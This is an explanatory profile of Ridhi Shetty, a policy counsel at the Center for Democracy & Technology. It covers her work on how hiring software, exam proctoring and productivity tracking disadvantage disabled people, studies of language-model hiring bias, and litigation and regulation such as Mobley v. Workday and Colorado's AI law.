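# Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy &amp; Technology: career and work

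## Who is Ridhi Shetty, and what does she do at the Center for Democracy & Technology?

Ridhi Shetty is a policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology policy. A policy counsel at an organisation like CDT is a lawyer who works on laws and regulations, usually through reports, comments to government agencies and public speaking rather than in court. Shetty focuses on the use of software and commercial data to decide who gets a job, a home or a loan, and much of her work concerns how those decisions affect disabled people.

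### Education and early work

Most public information about Shetty's background comes from a short biography at the National Press Foundation, a nonprofit that trains journalists. She briefed its fellows in November 2022. Shetty earned a B.A. at Rutgers University-Newark. Before law school, she worked at Aljira, a Newark nonprofit that used art to bring people together across social divides. She earned her law degree at American University Washington College of Law, where she was a student attorney in the Women and the Law Clinic. Such clinics let students handle real cases under a professor's supervision. She also interned at the District of Columbia Office of Human Rights, which investigates discrimination complaints, and at Responsive Law, a nonprofit that campaigns for more affordable legal help. The biography has no dates for any of this.

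She was also a research assistant on several scholarly projects. The biography names one, *Coding for Cultural Competency*, an article by Sherley Cruz in the 2019 volume of the *Tennessee Law Review*. Cruz taught at the same law school at the time and thanks Shetty and three others in the opening footnote. Cruz argues that apps, chatbots and online portals for people who cannot afford a lawyer will fail many of them unless designers allow for differences in language, literacy and culture, using Latinx communities in the United States as the example. Cruz also warns that users may give up their privacy without knowing it and that artificial intelligence may repeat existing biases. Both concerns are close to the two halves of Shetty's later job, but the argument is Cruz's, and the footnote doesn't show how much Shetty contributed to the article.

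### Her post at CDT

The biography also omits the year she joined CDT. The earliest sign of her there is *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools*, CDT's December 2020 report on hiring software and disability. The evidence for her authorship is indirect, so it is only a reasonable guess that she had joined by the end of 2020.

On *Disability Discrimination and Automated Surveillance Technologies*, a 2022 podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the host introduced Shetty and her colleague Lydia X. Z. Brown as policy counsels with CDT's Privacy & Data Project. The National Press Foundation's *Black, LGBT, Disabled People Face AI and Algorithmic Bias, Privacy Advocates Say* (2022), an account of her November briefing, lists her among the speakers as "Research Policy Counsel". The foundation's biography of her gives her title as "policy counsel",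 so "Research" is probably a slip.

A copy of CDT's staff page from January 2026, hosted on a mirror site, lists Shetty as Senior Policy Counsel, Privacy & Data Project. A version from CDT's own site gives job titles without names, and the matching title there is "Policy Counsel". The most likely explanation is that this version is older, because it also lists the disability-rights post as "policy counsel", while the mirror lists it as "project lead". On this evidence, she was promoted between November 2022 and January 2026. Whether she still held the senior post in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

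### CDT and its Privacy & Data Project

CDT dates from the mid-1990s; it said in December 2020 that it was 25 years old. In its 2025 submission to a House of Representatives committee, *Request for Information on Federal Comprehensive Data Privacy and Security Framework*, CDT described itself as nonpartisan and said its purpose was to advance "civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age". Alexandra Reeve Givens was its president and chief executive in January 2026. CDT has a European arm, a research team and an AI Governance Lab, and its policy staff work on issues including elections, free expression, government surveillance, cybersecurity and the technology used in public services.

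The Tech Policy Press biography of Eric Null, director of the Privacy & Data Project, is the clearest guide to the project's work on privacy law. Null joined CDT in January 2022 and has led its work on comprehensive privacy bills, including the proposed American Privacy Rights Act, and on privacy actions by federal and state agencies. He considers data minimization and civil rights protections essential to any privacy law. Data minimization means that an organisation should collect, keep and share only the data needed for the service a person asked for. The pairing of these protections explains why a privacy team employs a lawyer who specialises in discrimination. Data that one company gathers about people for one purpose can later help another company turn them down for a job or a flat. By January 2026 Null shared the project's leadership with Nathalie Maréchal.

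Shetty shares some policy areas with colleagues. CDT's January 2026 staff page lists Ariana Aboulafia as the lead on disability rights in technology policy and Matt Scherer as senior policy counsel for workers' rights and technology. Any of the three could therefore have written a CDT paper about disabled workers, so it is worth checking the byline before crediting Shetty.

People in such posts produce work that CDT's website files under categories including blog posts, briefs, comments, letters, press releases, reports and testimony. Comments are written submissions that US agencies invite from the public when they plan a rule or want information on a problem. Groups like CDT reply with legal argument and evidence, as in CDT's *Request for Comments on Tenant Screening* (2023), addressed to two federal agencies. In March 2021, a fairly representative month, CDT published a post calling for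 a stronger New York City bill on AI in hiring and another on state bills about auditing AI. It also filed a comment opposing a Department of Homeland Security plan to collect biometric data from foreign travellers, and joined a coalition letter on face recognition at airports. Comments go out in the organisation's name, so outsiders usually can't tell how much any one lawyer contributed.

### How she describes her remit

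At the start of the CSIS podcast, Shetty said her work is about "how data-driven decision-making affects access to economic opportunity for marginalized communities", and about where oversight and policymaking miss people who belong to more than one such community. By economic opportunity she meant employment, financial services and housing.

She then sorted the regulators she tries to reach according to what they can do. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Department of Housing and Urban Development each enforce anti-discrimination law in one area of life. The Federal Trade Commission polices commercial conduct more generally, so she looks to it to regulate vendors, the companies that make or sell the automated tools used by employers, landlords and schools. A regulator with power only over landlords may have trouble reaching a company that sells them screening software.

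Brown, who spoke next, described a job focused on how algorithms affect disabled people in public benefits, employment and surveillance. Shetty's work covers any marginalized group but focuses more narrowly on economic issues. Disability is still a large part of it, and most of what she said in the rest of the podcast was about disabled people.

The systems she discusses are ones that score, sort or monitor people, and she has no known public statement on advanced or general-purpose AI.

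### Algorithmic discrimination, disparate impact and proxies

Three terms recur throughout her field. *Algorithmic discrimination* occurs when an automated system causes unjustified worse treatment or outcomes for a legally protected group. *Disparate impact* is a legal theory under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it harms a protected group more than others, even without proof of intent. Its counterpart, disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of the protected trait itself. A *proxy* is data that stands in for a protected trait.

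CDT's December 2020 report gives a simple example of all three: software that rejects résumés with gaps in the work history, including gaps caused by cancer treatment. This can happen without any rule about illness, because vendors typically build such a tool by studying employees the client already considers successful and looking for what they have in common. If few of those employees ever spent a year out of work, an applicant who did gets a lower score.

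Suppose a long gap appears in the résumés of 10 percent of applicants without disabilities and 40 percent of disabled applicants. Software that rejects every résumé with a long gap passes 90 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, so disabled applicants pass at two-thirds the rate of the others. Auditors commonly use the four-fifths rule, which treats anything below 80 percent as too large a disparity. The software fails that test even though it has no field for disability, because the résumé gap acts as a proxy for it.

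Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main US law against disability discrimination, an employer can defend such a criterion only by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The law also protects individuals, so an applicant whom the software screened out because of a disability can object without proving a group-wide ratio like the one above. This matters because, as CDT argues, the four-fifths rule works poorly for disabilities, which vary enormously from person to person and which many applicants do not disclose to employers.

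Deleting the protected trait from the data mostly fails to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone explains that other information will act as a proxy for whatever the designer removed. The legal requirements also seem to conflict, because a system must not consider the protected trait if it is to avoid disparate treatment, but must consider it to avoid disparate impact. Cofone proposes altering the training data before the algorithm learns from it.

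That remedy is hard to apply to disability because data on disability are scarce, a problem Shetty raised in the podcast when discussing audits (she did not mention Cofone). People fear the stigma of disclosure, lack access to a formal diagnosis or do not know that they have a disability, and it is hard to correct a dataset for a trait it does not record. Shetty advised examining a tool's purpose, inputs and likely effects on disabled people before anyone uses it, and asking then which inputs might be proxies.

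The same arithmetic helps with the more abstract part of her remit, the people who fall between categories. Take 400 applicants, 100 in each of four groups, and a tool that passes them as follows:

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not disabled | 50 | 60 |
| Disabled | 60 | 35 |

In another made-up example, women and disabled applicants each pass at 47.5 percent, while men and applicants without disabilities each pass at 55 percent. Both ratios are about 0.86, above four-fifths, so an auditor who checks sex and disability separately finds nothing wrong. But disabled women pass at only 58 percent of the rate of disabled men or of women without disabilities. Shetty had this sort of problem in mind when she welcomed the EEOC's May 2022 guidance on hiring tools and asked for more that would cover disabled people who are "multiply-marginalized".

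### Publications

Two CDT reports make up the core of her signed work, and the evidence of her authorship is much stronger for *Ableism and Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies* (2022) than for the other. CDT's (2023) comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, cite the report as the work of Brown, Shetty, Scherer and Andrew Crawford. The host of the CSIS podcast also introduced Shetty as a co-author.

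Shetty's authorship of the December 2020 hiring report is less certain. Its acknowledgments list a funder, the Ford Foundation, and several reviewers, but it has no byline. The credit to Shetty comes from *Algorithm-Driven Hiring Tools* (2021), a post on a Syracuse University course blog that borrows the report's title and attributes the report to Brown, Shetty and Michelle Richardson. The attribution is secondhand, but it is specific and dates from within about six months of the report's publication, so the blogger probably took the names from CDT's own announcement. Shetty is probably a co-author, but the report's arguments are best attributed to CDT.

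| Year | Work | Shetty's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | *Coding for Cultural Competency*, by Cruz | Contributor (research assistant) |
| 2020 | *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools*, from CDT | Probable co-author, with Brown and Richardson |
| 2022 | *Ableism and Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies*, from CDT | Co-author, with Brown, Scherer and Crawford |

*Screened Out*, by Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024), deals with hiring tests and disabled workers, which falls within her subject, but it is not on the list because its suggested citation does not include her. She may well have signed shorter pieces for CDT. Her name was in the author menu of CDT's website in May 2024, but this is weak evidence because the menu also included the organisation's finance director and fundraising staff.

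## How, in her account, do automated systems discriminate against disabled people?

Shetty's explanation begins with the standards that designers build into software. A program that monitors an exam or scores an interview uses a model of an honest student or a promising employee, and it counts departures from that model against the person. Disabled people often depart from it for reasons unrelated to honesty or ability. Brown made the point more sharply on the CSIS podcast, saying that such tools are built on the assumption that there is a normal way for a body or brain to work, so they pick up on disabled people's differences "by definition, by design".

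### The 2022 surveillance report

In *Ableism and Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies*, Brown, Shetty and colleagues (2022) apply this argument to education, the criminal legal system, health care and work. The four authors share credit for every chapter, so a claim in the report is not necessarily Shetty's own. They drew on court complaints, journalism, academic research and government documents, and added the stories of six people, two of them under pseudonyms. Such evidence can show that a harm occurs, but not how common it is.

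They report that in one New Mexico school district, disabled students made up 18 percent of pupils but were the subject of 56 percent of threat assessments, the reviews schools hold when they fear a student may turn violent. If each review concerned a different student, a disabled student was nearly six times as likely as a classmate to face one. Vendors now sell software to guide these reviews and to scan students' social media, and the authors worry that it will speed up a bias that staff already have. That's plausible, but the New Mexico figures aren't evidence for it, because people ran those reviews.

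Federal law pushes states to verify home-care visits electronically. In one of the clearest health care examples of harm, Wiley Reading, a care worker who assists a woman with cerebral palsy, lost wages because the system generated wrong timesheets and could not record two carers at once. The authors are more concerned about the person receiving care, who must accept a detailed log of intimate needs, such as help with the toilet, or move to an institution.

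Discussing the criminal legal system on the podcast, Shetty said that people often mistake symptoms of mental illness for aggression. The report also covers software that predicts where crime will happen or how risky a defendant is. The authors doubt that equal outcomes across groups would be enough to justify these tools, because they consider the purposes of many such tools questionable or unjust.

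### Exam monitoring

Remote proctoring software runs on the test-taker's own computer and uses the webcam, microphone and screen recording to look for cheating. Its model of an honest candidate is someone who sits alone and silent, in view of the camera, for a whole section of the test. Shetty says it can flag behaviour such as using scratch paper, taking a break or stepping away from the screen. But a candidate with ADHD may need scratch paper, one with a bowel condition may need a break, and one who dictates answers has to speak aloud. A flag for cheating can lead to a disciplinary case. Brown added that disabled students must either disclose their disability beforehand, with no guarantee of an accommodation, or prove their innocence afterwards.

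Courtney Bergan's experience of the Law School Admission Test is the best-documented case in the 2022 report. Bergan had permission for breaks, but the remote proctor refused to let Bergan pause to use the bathroom or take medication. By the last section, Bergan was clicking through answers just to finish. Bergan also has a condition that causes uncontrolled eye movement and suspects that the software will flag it in a later exam. The fear is reasonable, but this had not happened.

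In another case, *Gordon v. State Bar of California*, three disabled law graduates sued over the rules of the remote bar exam. They offered to film their workspace with a second device and to scan the bathroom before using it. The bar insisted that they take the exam in person during the COVID-19 pandemic.

In both cases the problem was people enforcing a rigid rule, not an algorithm's judgment. Brown and colleagues also argue that proctoring systems flag disabled students more often than others, but they support this with essays and a survey of law students' concerns, not a comparison of flag rates. Given how the software works, they are probably right, but the size of the difference is unknown.

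Shetty's point about bright lights starts with face detection, which the software needs in order to monitor a student. Face detection has tended to work less well on dark skin, partly because developers trained it on too few dark-skinned faces, so students with dark skin shine a lamp at themselves. The lamp can cause pain during the exam for those who also have migraine, chronic pain or sensitivity to light. The software is built around a light-skinned face in ordinary room light, and students who don't fit that norm risk either failing the identity check or doing worse on the exam.

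Part of this chain is documented. Kiana Caton, a Black law graduate, planned to keep a light on her face throughout a two-day bar exam and said the light sometimes gave her a headache. Another examinee, an Arab American man, reported at least 75 failed attempts to verify his identity. Neither account mentions a disability, so the final step, in which the lamp sets off an existing condition, is a modest inference. The authors acknowledge that a 2022 government assessment found large gains in face recognition accuracy for women of color, but the assessment did not cover disability.

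### Interview scoring

Shetty told journalists at the National Press Foundation that software for scoring recorded interviews can capture vocal tics, facial expressions and fidgeting, which employers use to judge whether an applicant is trustworthy, confident or enthusiastic. She called this a misuse of biometric data because it measures how people speak and move instead of whether they can do the core of the job. Earlier that year, *CDT Comments to OSTP Highlight How Biometrics Impact Disabled People* (Shetty and Quay-de la Vallee, 2022) summarised CDT's evidence to the White House science office.

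*Algorithm-Driven Hiring Tools*, the December 2020 report, makes the argument in detail. A footnote in the 2022 surveillance report credits it to Brown, Shetty and Richardson. Some interview tools score eye contact, facial expression and vocal enthusiasm. An autistic applicant who looks away from the camera may lose points without learning that eye contact counted. Applicants who don't know what the software measures have no reason to ask for a different kind of interview, and the usual penalty is a rejection with no explanation.

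The three authors also argue that tests that look more relevant to the job can underrate disabled applicants. For example, an employer might test whether applicants for a sales job can sense how customers feel by asking them to match photographs of faces to emotions. Autistic people tend to do worse on such tests, but an autistic salesperson might work out a customer's mood from the conversation, which a photograph leaves out. Similarly, an applicant who does badly on a timed mental task may be perfectly capable of the work with a calculator or an assistive device. The Americans with Disabilities Act entitles applicants to an assessment that allows for such aids, and the authors think this individual approach may be incompatible with scoring applicants in bulk.

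By 2020 one vendor's system had analysed more than a million applicants, so the practice was widespread. The authors name no one who lost a job because of it. Their reasoning from how the tools work is strong, but it establishes a risk rather than a documented harm.

### Productivity tracking

Some employers log workers' keystrokes, mouse movements and location. Shetty objects that this shows "when they are performing the job" and not whether the work gets done. Workers who need to rest, use the bathroom often or take longer to process information will fall short of the norm of steady activity even if they finish everything on time. According to Brown and colleagues, the consequences can include docked pay, a missed promotion or automatic dismissal.

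Shetty also argues that tracking can cause disabilities as well as penalize workers who have them, because workers who are afraid to take breaks are more likely to get injured. Research on repetitive strain and stress at work supports the general link. The authors cite no published study by the federal institute for workplace safety on monitoring software specifically, and they ask the institute to do more research.

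Their main personal account comes from "Alma", a disabled academic adviser whose supervisor could see Alma's calendar and online activity. After discovering that Alma took breaks between meetings, the supervisor began to manage Alma's time and tasks closely. Alma's managers also judged success by the number of students seen. Alma had fewer meetings, and responded with surveys meant to show that they were good. Here too, a person imposed the penalty using information from the software. An employer could have used the same information more generously, so this example is stronger evidence against the manager than against the technology.

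### Why the bias is hard to measure

Disability data leaves out some people more than others because of stigma and missing diagnoses. Shetty told the journalists that women, people of color and transgender people are less likely to get an accurate diagnosis of disabilities that affect facial features, so the people she worries about most are the most likely to be missing from the data. On stigma, NBC New York reported a survey by Inclusively, a workplace software company, in which 56 percent of disabled workers did not disclose their need for accommodations.

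She also pointed out that the same disability can affect two people quite differently. A made-up example shows how an audit can miss the harm to some disabled applicants. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 are disabled, and 40 of those have a condition that a test handles badly. The test passes 10 percent of the 40, a sixth of the 60 percent rate for everyone else. Disabled applicants as a group then pass at 50 percent, which is 0.83 of the rate for the others and satisfies the four-fifths rule. If half of the 40 don't disclose their condition, the auditor counts them as nondisabled and the ratio rises to 0.93, which makes the test look nearly fair.

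Individuals also have trouble seeing the pattern. Shetty's example is software that rates the tone and word choice of customer service staff. A worker with a low rating may never connect it to a disability, and she thought this was one reason she knew of no disability claims over such technology. *Gordon* comes close, but the graduates were challenging the exam's rules rather than an algorithm's score.

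### What happened when disabled people took the tests

CDT's November 2024 study, *Screened Out*, which lists Shetty as a contributor, works around the lack of data by watching disabled people take hiring tests. Luria and colleagues recruited 17 disabled people aged 18 to 59. Eleven did or wanted hourly work, and six were lawyers or law students. Between November 2023 and May 2024, each participant attempted up to eight simulated assessments on practice websites for job seekers and then gave an hour-long interview.

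| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Arithmetic game | 7 of 17 could not complete it; 9 scored below the fifth percentile |
| Attention game | Only 1 of 7 participants with vision disabilities completed it |
| Choosing how to act in workplace scenarios | Of 7 participants with cognitive disabilities, 1 could not complete it and 4 scored in the bottom quarter |
| Recognising emotions in photographs | 2 of 17 could not complete it; the rest averaged 31.2 out of 100 |

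Nine of the 17 participants could not finish at least one test because of a disability. This is the most solid result because it needs no comparison group. A blind applicant whose screen reader can't interpret a game has no way to show any skill. Participants also felt that failing a test, or asking for help with it, would reveal their disability to an employer. One said it felt like a test of "how disabled are you?"

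The low scores are harder to interpret. Nine of the ten people who completed the arithmetic game scored below the fifth percentile of the site's users, when at most one would be likely to if the group were typical. But the site's users were probably practising for real applications, whereas the participants had no job at stake and sat through long sessions of tests. The sample is also tiny, and the researchers couldn't confirm that employers use identical versions.

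The study's evidence on interview scoring is weaker still. Fourteen participants recorded nine answers each, and software classified their facial expressions. It labelled 40 percent of the answers neutral, 18 percent angry and 17 percent surprised. It labelled only two answers happy, both from one participant, whose other seven it labelled disgusted. These labels look implausible for a job interview, but the study tested no nondisabled people, so the software may be just as inaccurate for them.

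Some participants liked parts of the technology, such as being able to take tests at home or prepare an answer before recording it. CDT had opposed tests like these for years before running the study, which is another reason to want a larger replication by someone else.

### Is software less biased than people?

Employers and vendors can reasonably answer that human recruiters discriminate too, and that a program at least applies the same rule to everyone. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, automated interviews and assessments were originally meant to reduce human bias, including bias against visible disabilities.

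Shetty replied on the podcast that software applies the standards it was designed to apply, and does so at scale, so one has to ask where those standards came from. She doesn't think having a person approve the final decision is enough. She wants organisations to check tools before using them, keep reviewing them afterwards, and reject any with a record of harm. She said CDT supports a complete ban on automated proctoring. According to the 2020 hiring report, bias may also be harder to catch in software, because a manager who would check a recruiter's past decisions might not think to check a program's.

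The strongest evidence for the employers' side comes from Wang, Shen and Thaler's *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026). They had 29 language models choose between pairs of invented résumés for 177 occupations, with 70,800 choices per model. The models that companies had trained to follow instructions picked disabled candidates 6 percent less often than otherwise identical ones. They compared this with an analysis of 169 experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to human employers, where disabled applicants received 41 percent fewer positive responses. The models' gap was also far smaller than the 26 percent found in an American experiment.

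The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one comes from simulated choices between two résumés and the other from real employers' decisions to call applicants back. But the gap is large enough that a language model is probably less biased than the average recruiter when reading résumés that openly state a disability. Shetty's objection to the idea that AI is *inherently* less biased still holds. The models differed in whether they favoured or penalised disabled candidates, and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the average penalty about two and a half times as large. In the one model family with fully public training data, the safety examples contained less about the equal standing of disabled people than about that of women or racial minorities. This may partly explain the increase, and it is the kind of origin she said people should look for.

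The results fit less well with her emphasis on people who belong to several marginalized groups. Wang and colleagues found no extra penalty for combinations such as being both Black and disabled. The models favoured women by 13 percent, so they would favour a disabled woman by about 5 percent over an equally qualified nondisabled man.

Two other studies are less favourable to the models, but each has a design that exaggerates the problem. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) gave five small models three candidates who differed only in their answer to a question about disability. All five most often chose the candidate who reported no disability, and declining to answer did not remove the disadvantage. Because the candidates were otherwise identical, even a slight preference could decide every choice. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues,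 2025) had six models write 2,820 conversations between hiring managers and found ableist content in 99.7 percent of those about disabled candidates. It counted remarks as mild as saying that a candidate could be as productive as anyone "with the right tools", and it measured language, not who got the job.

None of the three studies tests the main mechanism in Shetty's account, that a tool penalises a proxy for disability. Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's disability outright and apparently gave everyone an unbroken work history, so résumé gaps could not affect the results. But the models marked disabled candidates down further when a résumé listed no work experience, which lends her account some support. In the figures that Shetty and her co-authors used in 2020, about 37 percent of disabled people of working age had a job, compared with 79 percent of others, so a disabled applicant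 is more likely to have such a résumé.

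## Who does she think should answer for a discriminatory tool, and what should the law require?

Shetty wants both the employer that uses a discriminatory tool and the vendor that sold it to answer for the harm. On the CSIS podcast in 2022, she said employers are responsible for the tools they adopt, when choosing them and while using them, even though many rely heavily on vendors' promises. She was equally firm that vendors are responsible, since some advertise their products as less biased without having properly tested them for disability bias.

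Federal anti-discrimination law already covers employment agencies as well as employers. Shetty said vendors increasingly do an agency's work, so "they should be liable as employment agencies". If a company asks a recruitment agency for five accountants and the agency leaves out every disabled candidate, the agency itself has broken the law, whether or not the company knew. In Shetty's view, a vendor whose software cuts 500 applications to five is in much the same position.

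There is a practical case for holding both employers and vendors responsible. Shared liability would give vendors, who know how the tools work, a stronger legal reason to fix them, and would give employers more reason to ask hard questions before buying.

### What human oversight involves

Shetty does not think it is enough for a person to approve the final decision. That approval comes too late to help most applicants. Suppose software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 20. The recruiter can overrule the software about those 20 but never sees the other 480, so a disabled applicant ranked 300th gets no benefit from the human review.

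She wants checks to begin before an organisation buys a tool, with advice from disabled experts, who may notice problems others would miss. Later reviews should look for harms nobody predicted. She thinks organisations that accept a tool with well-documented harms should be accountable for that choice.

The duty to refuse is the hardest to apply. She didn't say how much evidence of harm should rule a tool out, or whether to compare the tool with the people it would replace. If language models penalise a disclosed disability less than human recruiters do, as Wang and colleagues' results suggest, rejecting a model for its documented bias could leave disabled applicants worse off. An employer also can't examine much when the vendor keeps its scoring method secret, which is a good reason to put duties on the vendor too.

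### The disability statutes, and a worked case

Shetty pointed to two main disability laws. The ADA forbids employers to treat people worse because of a disability. It also requires them to make reasonable accommodations, meaning changes to a job or test that let a disabled person take part, unless these would cause undue hardship. The Rehabilitation Act forbids organisations that receive federal money to exclude disabled people from the programmes it funds. A student wrongly flagged by exam software at a federally funded university could use the Rehabilitation Act. An applicant to a private company would normally rely on the ADA, which applies to employers with at least 15 workers.

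In May 2022, the EEOC published *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software*, its guidance on how the ADA applies to hiring software. The EEOC said an employer is in many cases responsible for a vendor's tool. If an applicant asks the vendor for an accommodation and the vendor ignores the request, the employer is probably liable even if it never heard about the request. The EEOC also warned that vendors who call a tool "bias-free" usually mean they have compared average results by race or sex, which can't rule out harm to a disabled individual. The Justice Department issued a parallel document.

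One of the EEOC's examples was video interview software that analyses speech patterns to judge how well applicants solve problems. In an invented case, Ana, who has a stammer, applies to be a data analyst. The software gives up to 50 points for what she says and up to 50 for how she says it, and it rejects anyone who scores below 60. Ana gets 42 for content and 12 for delivery, so she is rejected with 54. With a typical delivery score of 30, she would have passed with 72.

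To win under the ADA, Ana would have to show that:

- her stammer is a disability, meaning that it substantially limits a major life activity such as speaking (it need not be severe or constant);
- she can do the essential parts of the job, with a reasonable accommodation if she needs one;
- the stammer lowered her score and cost her the opportunity as a result.

She wouldn't need group statistics. The employer could plausibly argue that a radio presenter's job requires fluent speech, but that defence would be much weaker for a data analyst.

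Ana could also have asked for an accommodation by telling the employer that a medical condition might affect her result. She wouldn't have needed to mention the ADA. The employer could have asked for medical evidence, and would then have had to offer something like a written interview unless that caused undue hardship. But Ana had no reason to ask unless she knew that the software would score her speech.

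The same ignorance makes it hard to prove that the company rejected her because of her stammer. She has only a rejection email, and doesn't know that delivery counted, what the pass mark was or how many points she lost. A second applicant with the same stammer might score 20 for content and 12 for delivery, and would get the same email despite failing even with a typical delivery score. A court can make the company hand over its records, but usually only after the applicant has filed a complaint with enough facts to make the claim plausible.

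Shetty calls this information gap a big barrier to enforcement, and it is her main explanation for why there are so few disability claims over automated systems. She adds that some people are afraid to disclose a disability to the officials who would enforce the law. Her explanation is more likely than the alternative, that the tools do little harm, because CDT's 2024 study suggests that hiring tests shut disabled people out.

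### Police facial recognition and exam monitoring

Shetty said CDT supported stronger restrictions on two technologies. One was facial recognition, and CDT wanted a moratorium on police use of it until "strong, effective, robust protections" exist. She said these would include a review of each tool's effects before police adopt it, with a public comment period and a real say for the communities it would affect. Access Now, a digital rights group whose policy analyst spoke alongside her at the National Press Foundation, goes further and wants to ban facial recognition that enables mass surveillance.

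The case against a moratorium is that it would stop police from using the technology to identify suspects, victims and missing people, as well as stopping abusive uses. Police would then rely more on eyewitnesses, who also misidentify people. The condition for ending the moratorium is also vague, so the pause could easily become permanent. Accuracy has improved, but Brown argued on the podcast that better accuracy could make matters worse by helping police identify peaceful protesters. That is a strong argument against scanning crowds, but a much weaker one against checking a robbery suspect's photograph.

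CDT also supported an outright ban on automated exam monitoring. The main objection is that remote exams help disabled people who can't easily travel, and exam bodies may not offer them without a cheap way to deter cheating. A ban could therefore make refusals like the one in *Gordon* more common. Human monitors aren't necessarily kinder either, as Courtney Bergan found. Schools could still use live supervision or open-book exams. But without data on how often the software wrongly flags disabled students, the case for a total ban is weaker than the case for guaranteed accommodations.

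### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of vendor liability is a lawsuit filed in February 2023, after the podcast. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He argued that people with depression and anxiety do worse on the personality tests some employers required. Shetty is not known to have commented publicly on the case or on the later changes in federal and Colorado policy.

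The EEOC supported him with the same argument Shetty had made. In its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024), the EEOC argued that Workday was plausibly an employment agency, because agencies have long screened and referred applicants. It argued separately that Workday was plausibly an agent of the employers. Under that theory, a company that takes over part of an employer's role also takes on the employer's legal duties.

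Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the employment-agency theory in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) and did not let Mobley try it again. The statutes define an employment agency as one that regularly "procures" workers, which Lin took to mean finding workers. Mobley had found the jobs himself, and Workday became involved only when he applied.

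But Lin accepted the agent theory. The ADA and the laws on race and age discrimination all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the rejecting. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, though, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because its product has no part in choosing whom to hire.

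To show why the theory was needed, Lin imagined a vendor that sells a tool knowing it rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, and doesn't tell the employers who buy it. The employers don't intend to discriminate, so unless the vendor is liable for intentional discrimination, apparently nobody is. Shetty had worried about the same problem when she said vendors sit in a "gray area". The court rejected the legal argument she had chosen but left open a way to sue vendors, which was the result she wanted. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the employment-agency argument might work better against software that searches for candidates than against software that screens them.

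Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed, including the one on disability, but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley's claims proceeded partly because he had received so many rejections from many employers, sometimes in the middle of the night. Lin contrasted him with a plaintiff in another case who could point only to his own dismissal, "a single data point". Ana's situation is closer to that plaintiff's, since one rejection is weak evidence that her stammer was the reason.

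One objection to the agent theory is that agents normally work under someone's control, and an employer can't control a scoring method it isn't allowed to see. Chang (2026) defends the theory in the law review essay *Algorithm as Agent*, arguing that employers keep enough control because they can switch features off, overrule individual results or cancel the contract. Chang would also treat a vendor as an agent if its tool only makes recommendations but recruiters almost always follow them. This fits Shetty's doubts about human sign-off, although an applicant would rarely know how often recruiters overrule the software. California adopted a similar definition of "agent" in its October 2025 employment regulations.

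The case now more closely matches Shetty's account of proxies. In June 2026, according to the law firm FMG Law, the court let disability theories proceed based on the allegation that Workday's technology may rely on signals such as employment gaps. The plaintiffs want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. More than 15,000 people have joined a separate group claim about age.

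On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to block the classes and break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it argues that employers configure the features and make every hiring decision, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people in the age group. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. People who got the job have little reason to join the suit, so this comparison can't show whether the features raised the rejection rate. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, which is a more serious problem for them. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

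### Federal enforcement and Colorado's law

The EEOC removed its May 2022 guidance from its website after the change of administration in January 2025. The law firm Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) lists it among the removed documents, along with 2023 guidance on AI and disparate impact under Title VII, the main federal law on race and sex discrimination at work. The agency's AI pages were still missing when the National Law Review checked in March 2026. The guidance never had the force of law, so Ana's rights under the ADA haven't changed, but she and her employer have lost a clear official explanation of them.

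Federal enforcement against disparate impact has also shrunk. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas promised to "fully and robustly comply", according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these claims themselves. Chang argues that the agent theory is safe too, because it rests on the wording of the law and not on EEOC guidance. But the EEOC can demand an employer's records during an investigation, which an applicant can't do before suing, so its retreat makes the information gap worse.

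Colorado's 2024 AI law went further than federal law by requiring both the developers and the users of high-risk systems to guard against algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026. The AI company xAI had sued to challenge it a month earlier, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as focusing less on the technology and more on its real-world effects.

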